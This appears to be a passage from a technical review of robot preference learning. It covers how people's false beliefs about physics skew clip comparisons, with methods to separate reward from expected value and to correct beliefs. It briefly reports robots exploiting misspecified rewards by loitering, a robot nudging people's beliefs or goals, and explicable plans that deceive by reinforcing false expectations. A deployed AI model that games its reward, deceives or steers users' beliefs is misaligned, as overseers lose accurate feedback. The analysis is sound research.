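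Estimating people's physics together with the objective is harder if their beliefs change while they answer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier methods of modelling people's mistakes, including Reddy and colleagues', assume that people behave the same way throughout. Reddy and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for people who have practised with a system and still find it unintuitive. It is less reasonable for somebody seeing a robot for the first time. Gong and Zhang limited their coffee study to seven runs per robot, partly to keep participants from learning too much from them, but this limit also left GeReL with very little data.

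## Recovering the objective without estimating the person's physics

A robot that needs only the person's objective may not have to work out what they believe about physics. Marklund and Van Roy propose fitting a reward function $r$ and a value function $V$ to people's choices between clips. $V$ gives the reward a person expects after a clip, depending on its last state. The robot then pursues $r$ and ignores $V$. If someone wrongly believes that the treasure grid wraps around, the learner can record a high value at the left edge instead of a reward.

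The learner puts the bootstrapped return into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts $r$ and $V$ together until they fit the choices as well as possible. On a small grid, it can store a separate reward for each state-action pair and a value for each state. On larger problems, neural networks would compute both.

The methods in the previous section derive a person's expectations from an objective and an internal dynamics model, whereas here $V$ can be any function of the last state. The learner therefore doesn't have to identify whether the person is wrong about physics, wrong about the robot's skill or bad at planning.

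Most methods still have no separate function for what people expect. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), for example, scores each trajectory only by its predicted rewards, and Wang and Fitzgerald fit a single value function to people's corrections.

### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy's theorem connects preferences between clips to preferences between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over endless trajectories, such as the distribution over a robot's possible futures under some policy. The robot needs people's preferences between lotteries, but people can only judge clips.

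The first axiom is that some reward function captures what the person wants. Let $J_\gamma(\ell)$ be the average total reward from lottery $\ell$ with discount factor $\gamma$. The person prefers lottery $\ell$ to lottery $\ell'$, or is indifferent, exactly when

$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1}\left[J_\gamma(\ell) - J_\gamma(\ell')\right] \geq 0$$

Letting $\gamma$ approach 1 avoids subtracting one infinite total from another.

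The second axiom is that people judge a clip by the future they imagine after it. Let $L(\tau)$ be the lottery that begins with clip $\tau$ and continues with the policy $\pi_H$ and the dynamics $T_H$ that the person has in mind. Then, for all clips,

$$\tau_1 \succeq \tau_2 \iff L(\tau_1) \succeq L(\tau_2)$$

Both $\pi_H$ and $T_H$ can be wrong, but the person must believe that a clip's effects wear off, so that the clip doesn't change how often the robot visits each state in the long run.

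If both axioms hold, some pair $(r, V)$ reproduces all the person's choices between clips. In every such pair, $r$ ranks all lotteries as the person does. These include the lotteries that the true physics produces, so a robot that knows the true physics can safely pursue $r$.

The proof starts by adding up the rewards in a clip and its imagined future. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step in that imagined future. Measured relative to this average, the total is

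$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\left[r(s_t,a_t) - \bar r\right] + V_H(s_N)$$

which is a bootstrapped return. A false belief can change $\bar r$ and $V_H$. But $\bar r$ is the same at every step, and subtracting a constant from every step of an endless trajectory doesn't affect which lottery is better.

The proof must also rule out a pair that fits the choices equally well but whose reward includes part of the belief. It does this by comparing clips that end in the same state, where $V$ makes no difference. Suppose two candidate reward functions both give the best possible step 1 point and the worst 0, but one gives a certain step 0.6 and the other gives it 0.4. A clip that repeats this step 100 times scores 60 under the first function and 40 under the second, while a clip of 50 best steps and 50 worst steps scores 50 under both. The two functions predict opposite choices between these clips, so they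 can't both be right. Long enough clips reveal smaller differences in the same way.

The theorem requires people to have preferences even about the clips that are physically impossible, such as one in which a robot drives forward 100 times from the same spot. People might have such preferences, if *RENEW* is right that people asked for a preference will choose a robot that teleports to its goal. Short clips are enough if people follow the Bradley–Terry formula, because how often they make each choice then shows how far apart the scores are.

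The requirement that effects wear off excludes some accidents. If a fall permanently broke the robot, so that it lost points forever, the long-run average would change, and no finite $V$ could represent that effect.

### Two people with one goal

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid and stay there. That corner was worth one point per step and every other cell was worth nothing. Both people expected the robot to get closer to the corner with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise to stay put. One knew the robot couldn't pass through walls. The other believed it could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so placed a high value on the other corners too.

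The two people compared random clips of length three and chose between them by bootstrapped return, with noise given by the Bradley–Terry formula. To make the problem harder, the researchers removed pairs of clips that ended in the same cell. The learner recovered the same reward function from both people. It needed about 15,000 comparisons from each to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where the worst cell is 0 and the best is 1.

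That is a lot of comparisons for 25 cells. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and at that rate these would take 12 to 21 hours.

Learning became much slower when the researchers multiplied the first person's values by two, four or eight. The formula for the information in a comparison explains why. If two clips differ only by one point of reward, a person picks the better one 73 per cent of the time. If the same clip's expected future is also worth four points more, they pick it 99.3 per cent of the time, and each answer contains about a thirtieth as much information about the reward.

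The simulated people followed exactly the choice model that the learner assumed, so the experiment shows that the method can work with a finite amount of data, but not that it would work on real people.

### Clips that end in the same state

The learner can avoid most of this delay by choosing pairs of clips with a common last state. The expected future is then the same for both, and it cancels:

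$$\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V_H(s_N)\right] - \left[\sum_t r(s'_t,a'_t) + V_H(s_N)\right] = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - \sum_t r(s'_t,a'_t)$$

The person's beliefs about the future no longer affect the answer, so even a learner that uses the partial return can interpret the answer correctly. In the simulation, such pairs sped up learning, and they helped most when the values were large.

Making both clips end in the same state is harder than it sounds. In the braking example, the clips of the fast and slow robots end at the same mark on the floor, but the robots are moving at different speeds there, so their states differ. If both clips continued until the robots had stopped in the same place, beliefs about stopping distance would no longer affect the comparison. But a robot that has hit the shelf can't end in the same state as one that hasn't, unless the second clip begins with the damage already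 done.

### When people choose in other ways

The table shows whether each learner recovers the person's objective in Marklund and Van Roy's analysis, given unlimited data and knowledge of the true dynamics wherever the learner needs it.

| How the person chooses | Learner uses partial return | Learner uses cumulative advantage | Learner uses bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
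| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped learner can handle people who choose by partial return because it can set $V$ to zero. A learner that uses the cumulative advantage can't do this. Suppose staying in a good state gives a reward of −0.1, while leaving gives 0 but leads to a state where every step gives −1. People who judge a one-step clip only by what happens in it will prefer leaving. From their preferences, this learner ranks leaving as the best action, so the robot leaves.

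When people with correct beliefs choose by cumulative advantage, the learned reward is good only for the dynamics they had in mind. The partial-return and bootstrapped learners learn the advantages as rewards, and these may be wrong if the robot moves to an environment with different dynamics.

Every learner fails when the person's beliefs are wrong. The bootstrapped learner can't absorb the false belief into $V$, because the belief affects the score of each action inside the clip. In the invented row of nine cells, a person who thinks the row wraps around considers "left" the best action in the first cell, so its advantage is zero. The learner uses that zero as the reward. In reality, pressing "left" there bumps the robot into the edge and leaves it where it is, so it can collect zero forever. The advantages on the trip to the treasure add up to −7, so the robot never makes the trip.

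Someone with the same belief who chose by bootstrapped return would rate that clip lower because the robot made no progress. The method's success therefore depends on whether people judge an action by what they thought it would do or by where the robot ended up.

### Means mistaken for ends

The bottom row of the table matters most for current practice, because most learners use the partial return although people seem to look ahead. Marklund and colleagues show in their 2025 paper how bad the result can be. They consider one-step clips in which both robots start in the same state. People who choose by bootstrapped return then differ in their scores only through the value of the state each robot reaches, and the learner can explain this only by the reward of that state. If the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is

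$$\hat r(s) = V(s) + \text{constant}$$

This holds for any $V$, including one based on false physics. A person who believes the grid wraps around would teach the robot that the left edge is good in itself, although going there doesn't even help it reach the treasure. With longer clips, the learner recovers a mixture of reward and value.

Even correct values can do great harm when used as rewards. Marklund and colleagues give an example with three states, which might describe a delivery robot. The robot gets 0 points for waiting in the hall, −1 per step for standing in a doorway, and 20 for delivering a parcel in the room beyond. It then returns to the hall, where each attempt to reach the doorway has a 1 per cent chance of success. The best policy is to keep trying, which earns about 0.19 points per step. But if the learned reward for the doorway is above 0.2 instead of −1, the robot does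 best under the learned reward by standing there for ever, which is the worst possible policy under the true one. With these numbers, a learned reward that is 93 per cent true reward and 7 per cent value is enough to cause this.

Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, leads to this outcome if the final reward is large enough and hard enough to reach again. They cite a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a program had to climb a ladder to get a key. The program stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The learned reward favoured being there, and completing the level would have ended the game.

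Advantages are safer than values when a learner mistakes them for rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* proves that using the exact optimal advantage as the reward preserves the optimal policies. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero, so the robot gains nothing by delaying. Estimation errors can break this guarantee if they give a loop a positive total reward.

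The doorway example also shows a risk in Marklund and Van Roy's method, which has to remove nearly all of the value from the reward. An error of 0.1 on their scale would be 2.1 points here, since the rewards run from −1 to 20, and an error of 1.2 points at the doorway is enough to keep the robot there. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that perfect separation may be too difficult, though they say their definition of a mixture is probably too strict for real settings.

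### Errors inside the clip

A value function can represent only beliefs about what follows a clip's last state. Suppose a gripper squeezes a cup with 15 newtons and a viewer thinks it is using three. The viewer gives the clip credit for a gentle grip, but the learner assigns that credit to the hard grip in the robot's records, so the learned objective will treat squeezing hard as acceptable. Choosing clips that end in the same state doesn't help, because the error is in the sum of rewards over the clip.

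Lang and Forré address this by separating the return of the true trajectory from the return of what the person observed, and linking the two with a model of the person's beliefs. This could work in the cup example, but it requires the belief modelling that Marklund and Van Roy hoped to avoid.

The method fails even more clearly when people judge plans. In the earlier example of a short plan beside a drop and a longer detour, both plans end at the goal, so $V$ cancels, but the person fears a fall in the middle of the plan. A learner with a value function would therefore infer the same false penalty of about 4.7 points per edge tile as a learner without one. The participants in the slippery-ground trial also judged plans, so the best evidence that beliefs about physics change feedback comes from a case this method doesn't cover.

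People can have the same fear when judging a complete clip. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* distinguishes two ways a car that has driven safely along a cliff could later go over the edge. It may fail to repeat the clip's path exactly, or it may drive badly after the path ends. $V$ can account for the second worry, but the first makes the path itself look bad to the person, and the learner will probably mistake this for a dislike of cliffs.

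### Separating reward from value in practice

Even when beliefs concern only the future, engineers can collect data that don't separate them from the reward. Suppose each action has one certain outcome and both clips in every pair start in the same state. Take any function $\phi$ of the state, and change the two estimates to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \phi(s) - \phi(s'), \qquad V'(s) = V(s) + \phi(s)$$

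where $s'$ is the state that follows. Over a whole clip the changes cancel except for $\phi(s_0)$, which is the same for both clips. The new estimates therefore predict every choice exactly as well as the old ones. If $\phi = -V$, all of the value has moved into the reward.

This is potential shaping, so it usually does no harm while the robot stays where it is, but the false belief can reappear when the robot moves somewhere with different dynamics. Comparing clips that start in different states removes the ambiguity, and Marklund and Van Roy's simulation used such comparisons. But it is also natural to compare clips that start in the same state, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that each pair does.

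Comparing clips that start in different states causes another difficulty. In Knox and colleagues' data, people partly allowed for how good a clip's starting position was, but the bootstrapped return ignores this. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a third function for the starting state. This would fit such people better, but the new function could also absorb $\phi(s_0)$, which would bring back the ambiguity.

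The theorem also determines the reward only up to an added constant. The constant is harmless in a task that never ends, but it matters in one that can end early. Knox and colleagues point out that if a robot loses one point for each step towards a goal, adding two points to every step makes it avoid the goal. Clips that end early help to determine the constant, and when they removed these clips, their partial-return learner did worse than random behaviour.

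Neural networks may make the separation even harder, because they generalise between similar states and the last frame of a robot video looks almost the same as the one before it. Marklund and Van Roy describe how to use networks but report results only for the small grid.

Nobody has tested the full method on human choices. The nearest evidence comes from Knox and colleagues, who learned rewards from their delivery-van data with a version of the bootstrapped return that used optimal values. Learning with regret did at least as well for every amount of data they tried. That is a little discouraging, because the method fails when people have false beliefs and choose by regret. But these participants had learned what each action did, so an action's expected and actual results nearly always matched. Testing people on clips in which a robot tries something they wrongly expect to work would show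 whether they judge by expected or actual results.

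## Correcting the person's beliefs or changing the question

Engineers can try to correct people's beliefs by explaining how the robot works or showing them what it does, or they can ask a question that depends less on physics. These approaches are all easier than estimating someone's internal dynamics model. Most of the experiments measured whether people's answers changed, but few measured whether the robot learned a better objective.

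### Telling people what the robot can do

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* recommends telling people about a robot's known limits, such as a vehicle's unusually limited turning radius, before asking them for comparisons. The slippery-ground trial gives good reason to think this can work, since a few lines of text moved people's ratings of the danger by about a standard deviation. But people in that trial were told outright that the edges were safe or that they were dangerous. What engineers know about a robot is often more technical, and Dandekar and colleagues warn that the approach works only if people can understand what they are told.

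For the robot that brakes in front of a shelf, the statement "It slows down at two metres per second squared" is true, but it probably won't help someone who thinks that doubling the speed doubles the stopping distance. They would have to calculate the distance themselves, and people who compare clips every few seconds won't do that. Telling them "It needs a metre to stop from top speed" would help.

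Engineers can check whether an explanation worked by asking people to predict what the robot will do. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a test in which people learn the policies of two simulated robots and then predict the robots' actions in new environments, where remembering the examples isn't enough. However, the researchers replaced familiar things with abstract shapes, such as yellow squares for mud, to keep participants' prior beliefs out of the results. A test of beliefs about physics would have to show familiar things, so that participants apply those beliefs.

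### Showing the robot's current behaviour

Dandekar and colleagues also suggest alternating between training the robot and collecting comparisons, and showing people clips of the latest policy before each round of comparisons. The only step this adds to the usual procedure is running the current policy and recording it. The clips would help people update their beliefs as the robot improves.

Their evidence, the driving experiment, doesn't show that clips make answers more accurate, because the researchers didn't train a car on each group's answers and compare the results. If anything, it shows how easily a single unrepresentative clip can sway people.

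Dandekar and colleagues see this danger and distinguish calibration from manipulation. Engineers calibrate people's beliefs by showing unfiltered, representative clips of what the robot does, and manipulate people by hiding its failures or otherwise picking clips to push the answers towards a result the engineers want.

That rule suits beliefs about skill better than beliefs about physics. Clips of a robot that always drives slowly can be representative without showing how far it would slide at top speed. Representative clips also tend to leave out rare accidents. If the robot falls in one run out of a hundred, ten randomly chosen runs will include no fall about 90 per cent of the time. People would learn more from a braking test at top speed, even if the robot never normally drives that way. Engineers could show such a test honestly by explaining how they chose it.

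### Letting people see what happens

People have to guess less when they judge a motion the robot has carried out than when they judge a plan. But watching can't correct the beliefs of a cautious person who never lets the robot try the disputed action. Shaheen and colleagues also cite research on risk suggesting that beliefs often resist contrary evidence. For example, someone who sees the robot cross safely may decide that it was lucky.

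Even an open-minded person may need a lot of evidence. Return to the short plan with four tiles beside a drop, and suppose that the ground is firm but a person thinks each of these tiles carries a 5 per cent chance of a fall. They hold this belief as firmly as if they had watched 20 such steps and seen one fall. After $n$ further safe steps, a person who updates by the rules of probability will think the robot has a chance of

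$$\frac{19 + n}{23 + n}$$

of getting past all four tiles. This starts at 0.83, and the person will prefer the short plan to the detour only when it rises above about 0.96. That takes 80 safe steps, or 20 complete runs. If the person rejects the plan each time, they see none of them.

People correct the opposite mistake faster, though only after seeing a fall. If each tile carries a 5 per cent chance of a fall but the person thinks the ground is firm, they will approve the short plan. In ten runs, they have an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall.

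Ordinary preference learning can also fail to correct overly cautious beliefs, because the clips come from the robot's own recent behaviour. Early in training, a clumsy robot will wander along edges and people will see that nothing happens. Once it has learned to avoid edges, it stops producing the clips that might change anyone's mind. Engineers could have the robot perform the disputed action where a fall does no harm, such as above a foam mat, or in a simulator if its physics is accurate.

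### A robot that teaches people how it moves

A robot could also choose its movements so that people learn its physics faster. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues tried this with a real arm in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*. They describe a person's current beliefs by a list of numbers, $\theta_H$, such as how far the arm moves in response to a command. These numbers change as the person gains experience:

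$$\theta_H^{t+1} = f\left(\theta_H^{0},\ x^{0:t+1},\ u_H^{0:t}\right)$$

Here $\theta_H^0$ is the person's initial belief, $x^{0:t+1}$ is everything the arm has done so far, and $u_H^{0:t}$ is every command the person has given. Nobody knows the right formula for $f$, so the researchers trained a neural network to approximate it. They recorded people steering an unfamiliar robot and adjusted the network until the beliefs it predicted made the recorded commands as likely as possible. To keep the calculation manageable, they assumed that people think of the arm's physics as linear and have a quadratic objective.

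The robot then plans its own actions $u_R$ to maximise

$$-\lVert \theta_H - \theta^* \rVert^2 - \lVert u - u_H \rVert^2$$

where $\theta^*$ describes the true physics and $u$ is the movement that the arm makes, an equal mixture of the person's command and the robot's. The first term rewards the robot for bringing the person's beliefs closer to the truth, and the second discourages it from interfering more than it has to.

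In the experiment, people pointed a finger at a webcam to steer the arm round four targets in a diamond. Software made the arm drift consistently in one direction. Twelve people supplied the data for the network, and another ten took part in the test. Each of the ten steered one version of the arm with teaching and one without, making three attempts of about a minute with each version. The drift was in a different direction for the two versions.

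People's commands were closer to optimal when the robot was teaching ($F(1,19) = 12.943$, $p = 0.001$). The robot taught by exaggerating the drift at first, which led people to correct for it sooner. Yet people did not feel that they performed better ($p = 0.689$) or understood the arm's physics better ($p = 0.299$). Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions may have been too short for anyone to notice a difference.

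People may also have learned a physical skill that they could not have put into words. Students in the pendulum experiments caught the ball in a way that fit the correct physics but then drew its path wrongly, so better steering may not make anyone a better judge of clips. The robot was still supplying half of every movement when the researchers measured people's commands, and the study did not end with a test in which people steered alone. All the participants also had technical backgrounds.

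Teaching by exaggeration is hard to reconcile with the advice to show people only representative behaviour, because someone who judged clips halfway through a lesson might believe that the arm drifts more than it does. The same equations also work when $\theta_H$ describes what the person wants. In one simulation, a person preferred to move the arm straight towards a cup, and the robot steered them towards approaching from above because straight grasps tend to fail. That may be good assistance, but a robot shouldn't change someone's objective while learning it.

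### Asking about outcomes or decisions

If someone's beliefs about physics are hard to change, asking a different question might keep those beliefs from affecting the answer. A person who judges a fully visible clip only by its partial return doesn't need to predict anything. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested several ways of getting people to judge by partial return or by regret, mostly with the delivery van on a grid. The table shows whether each method brought people's answers closer to the intended model than those of a control group.

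| What the researchers did | People in each group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's score | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate the score | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught them on the van, then switched to a spaceship task | 10 | Yes | No clear change |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No significant change |

Displaying the score isn't practical, because engineers would already need to know the objective, but changing the question takes almost no effort. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new task tired people.

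To say which path reflects better decision-making, a person has to imagine what else the robot could have done, so any false beliefs they have about physics are more likely to affect the answer. Asking about immediate outcomes should prevent much of this effect. It would not help with plans, or with things the video doesn't show, such as how hard a gripper squeezes a cup.

Asking about immediate outcomes also discards people's correct predictions. In the braking example, the fast robot reaches the mark sooner, so even a person who knows it is about to hit the shelf should say that its immediate outcome is better. The learner would then have to learn about crashes from other clips. Answers that fit the preference model better also don't guarantee a better objective. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to follow partial return, those people's answers fitted that model much better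 than the control group's did, but the rewards learned from them produced good behaviour less often than the control group's. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of identifying a reward from partial returns.

People don't entirely follow instructions about how to judge. In the spaceship task, the preferences of people who had learned to use partial return fitted that model less well than the control group's preferences fitted regret. In a version of the van task with random tunnels, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to draw attention to where the van ended up, but it moved people's preferences significantly towards regret.

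All these participants learned how the van moved before they compared anything, so the experiments don't test whether asking about outcomes keeps people's false beliefs about physics out of the learned objective. Giving some participants the wrong rules could test this. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest learning from answers to more than one kind of question. If a person thinks a clip had a good immediate outcome but showed poor decision-making, the difference between those answers might reveal what they expected to happen next.

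### Asking which motion is realistic

Dynamics Learning from Human Feedback uses people's intuitions about physics instead of trying to keep them out. People see two imagined motions and say which is more realistic, and the answers train a simulator. The method uses the Bradley–Terry formula with the score

$$G(\tau) = \sum_t \ln \hat{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $\hat T$ is the simulator's transition function. A motion scores highly if the simulator considers each step likely, so fitting the answers makes realistic steps more probable.

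This takes a great many answers. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million to train a simulator from nothing as well as 1,000 recorded transitions would have done. At three to five seconds each, that is roughly 800 to 1,400 hours of judging. RENEW itself is a more economical version for repairing a simulator that already works fairly well:

1. Several copies of the simulator predict what will happen from many starting points, and the program notes where they disagree.
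2. It generates imagined steps, mostly from the places with the most disagreement.
3. A judge picks the more realistic step in each pair.
4. The program adjusts the simulators to fit the answers, and then repeats the process.

This corrected most of the errors in small simulated mazes using 1,600 answers, which would take a person about two hours to provide. The table shows the percentage of transitions that each simulator predicted correctly.

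| Maze | Before | Questions chosen at random | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

In the box-pushing game Sokoban, random questions made the simulator worse, while RENEW improved it. But in two tasks with continuous motion, a car on a hill and a swinging two-part arm, random questions did better than RENEW when both methods used simple pairs. These results matter more than those from the mazes because real robots move continuously.

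A program, not a person, answered these questions. It compared each imagined step with the true one and picked the closer match, so the results show what the method can do with a judge who is always right about physics. Bhamidipaty and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their aim to coarse errors, such as objects that pass through walls. They also cite a benchmark with 67,000 human annotations as evidence that people reliably notice such errors in generated video. People are less reliable at judging spin and falling objects.

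The doll-sized robot that dropped soda-can tabs shows what could go wrong. If 30 of 40 people again chose the version with weak gravity, this time as the more realistic one, the simulator would fit their answers best when

$$\frac{\hat T(\text{slow fall})}{\hat T(\text{slow fall}) + \hat T(\text{real fall})} = \frac{30}{40}$$

It would then assign the slow fall three times the probability of the real one. A robot trained in that simulator would act as if it had more than twice as long to catch a falling tab as it really has. RENEW could make this error worse by concentrating on situations that the original data cover poorly. Those may well be unusual situations, such as a skid or a heavy load, that people have little experience with too.

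A simulator trained on answers about realism in effect learns the person's internal dynamics model $T_H$. That is a problem if engineers want the true physics, but a learner needs $T_H to separate the person's beliefs from their objective. The robot could learn $T$ from its own sensors and $T_H$ from questions about realism, then use both to interpret preferences. Bhamidipaty and colleagues don't propose this, and it might require too many answers to be practical for anything complicated.

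### Doing what people expect

Some researchers propose that the robot adapt its behaviour to people's false expectations. *Explicable planning* means choosing the behaviour an observer expects, even if something else would be more efficient. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) used people's feedback to learn which differences between plans made a robot seem strange. In tests with a simulated car and a real delivery robot, its plans scored higher on explicability than optimal plans did.

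Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Explicable Policy Search*, extended the idea to continuous motion with random outcomes. Their robot maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p \,\Vert\, p_H\right)$$

Here $r$ is a reward function that engineers supplied, $p$ gives the probabilities of the robot's possible trajectories, and $p_H$ gives the probabilities the person expects. The second term is zero if $p$ and $p_H$ match and grows as the robot does things the person would consider unlikely. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this mismatch matters.

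To estimate $p_H$, people say which of two clips they expected more, and the program fits a score to their answers:

$$u(s_t, a_t) = \ln T_H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) + \ln \pi_H(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The score combines what the person believes about physics with what they expect the robot to choose. The program doesn't have to separate the two, because it uses the score only to predict whether a motion will seem strange. This works only because $r$ comes from a separate source, so explicable planning can't replace preference learning when the objective is unknown.

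Gong and Zhang simulated a choice between ice and sand much like the one in Gong's tests of PrefBias. Again, the robot could handle ice, but the simulated person feared it and trusted the sand. The table gives the average return in two versions of the task, one where the robot easily got stuck in sand and one where sand only slowed it.

| What the robot pursued | Gets stuck in sand | Slower on sand |
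|---|---|---|
| Engineers' reward and expectations | 96.8 | 92.4 |
| Engineers' reward only | 94.5 | 93.3 |
| Expectations only | −50.8 | 26.5 |

The robot with both aims took the icy road when sand was likely to trap it, but took the sandy road when sand would only slow it down, giving up about one point. Gong and Zhang tuned $\lambda$ by hand to show these different behaviours. A larger $\lambda$ could have sent the robot into the sand both times.

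The plans beside a drop show how the loss depends on the direction of the person's mistake. Suppose surprising the person loses five points. If the ground is firm and the person expects the detour, the robot takes the detour and gives up four points. If the ground is slippery and the person expects the short plan, following that plan would lose 14.9 points on average, so the robot surprises them. If the penalty for surprise were 20 points, the robot would take the short plan and fall in almost one run out of five.

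Gong and Zhang also tested people with a simulated car following another that suddenly slows down. They first showed participants how the car braked in normal conditions, then asked what it would do in sleet. Of 14 people, 12 expected it to slow down effectively. A car trained only on these expectations braked in its lane and came dangerously close to the car ahead. When training also included the engineers' reward, the car braked first and then changed lanes.

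Eleven new participants rated the results from 1 to 10. Braking and then changing lanes averaged 7.6, braking alone 5.9, and changing lanes at once 5.0, although changing lanes at once was the most efficient response in sleet. The overall difference was significant ($p = 0.037$), but the test treated the 33 ratings as independent even though each person gave three. Gong and Zhang take these ratings as further evidence that people misjudged the brakes. The study comes close to linking a natural misconception to a preference, but the beliefs and the ratings came from different groups. Seeing the car brake well on a normal road may also have led raters to favor braking, and some may just dislike sudden swerves.

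A robot that does what people expect may also preserve their false beliefs. The 2016 paper on explicable plans mentions the extreme case, in which a robot deceives people by reinforcing a false expectation. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) accounts for people learning as they watch. After seeing a robot fly, someone who didn't know it could will expect it to fly again when it needs to. By the same reasoning, a robot that takes a detour to avoid surprising people never shows them that the edge is safe.

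*Expectation Alignment* (2024) concerns people who write the reward function themselves. In its example, a person wrongly believes that pressing a certain button will take the robot to its goal, so they write a reward that makes the robot press it. The reward is reasonable given that belief. The paper points out that there may be no single reward function that produces what the person expects under both their beliefs and the true dynamics. The robot should therefore look for behaviour that meets the person's expectations in the real world, or recognise that it can't meet them. In the latter case, it would have a reason to tell the person about the button.

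### Using a machine as the judge

Engineers could have a vision-language model judge some of the comparisons instead of people, and give it the robot's full specification each time. Dandekar and colleagues chose GPT-4 to rate people's comments partly because language models tend to be more consistent than human raters. But a consistent model that predicts braking incorrectly may repeat the error in every label.

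A model trained on a great deal of video may still have a poor grasp of physics. *RENEW* cites tests in which large video-generating models broke basic rules, for example by showing solid objects passing through each other. Those models generate video rather than judging it, so a model used as a judge might do better or worse. A model that learned to judge from human comparisons could also learn people's mistakes along with their preferences.

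Engineers could test a candidate judge on the physics problems that people fail, such as the disc and the rim, the satellite with its solar panels and the tiny falling tabs, and check its answers against measurements. They should use both complete clips and clips that stop early, since a model that recognises a crash may still fail to predict one. Even a judge that passed would need information about how well this robot's brakes work on the floor where it operates.
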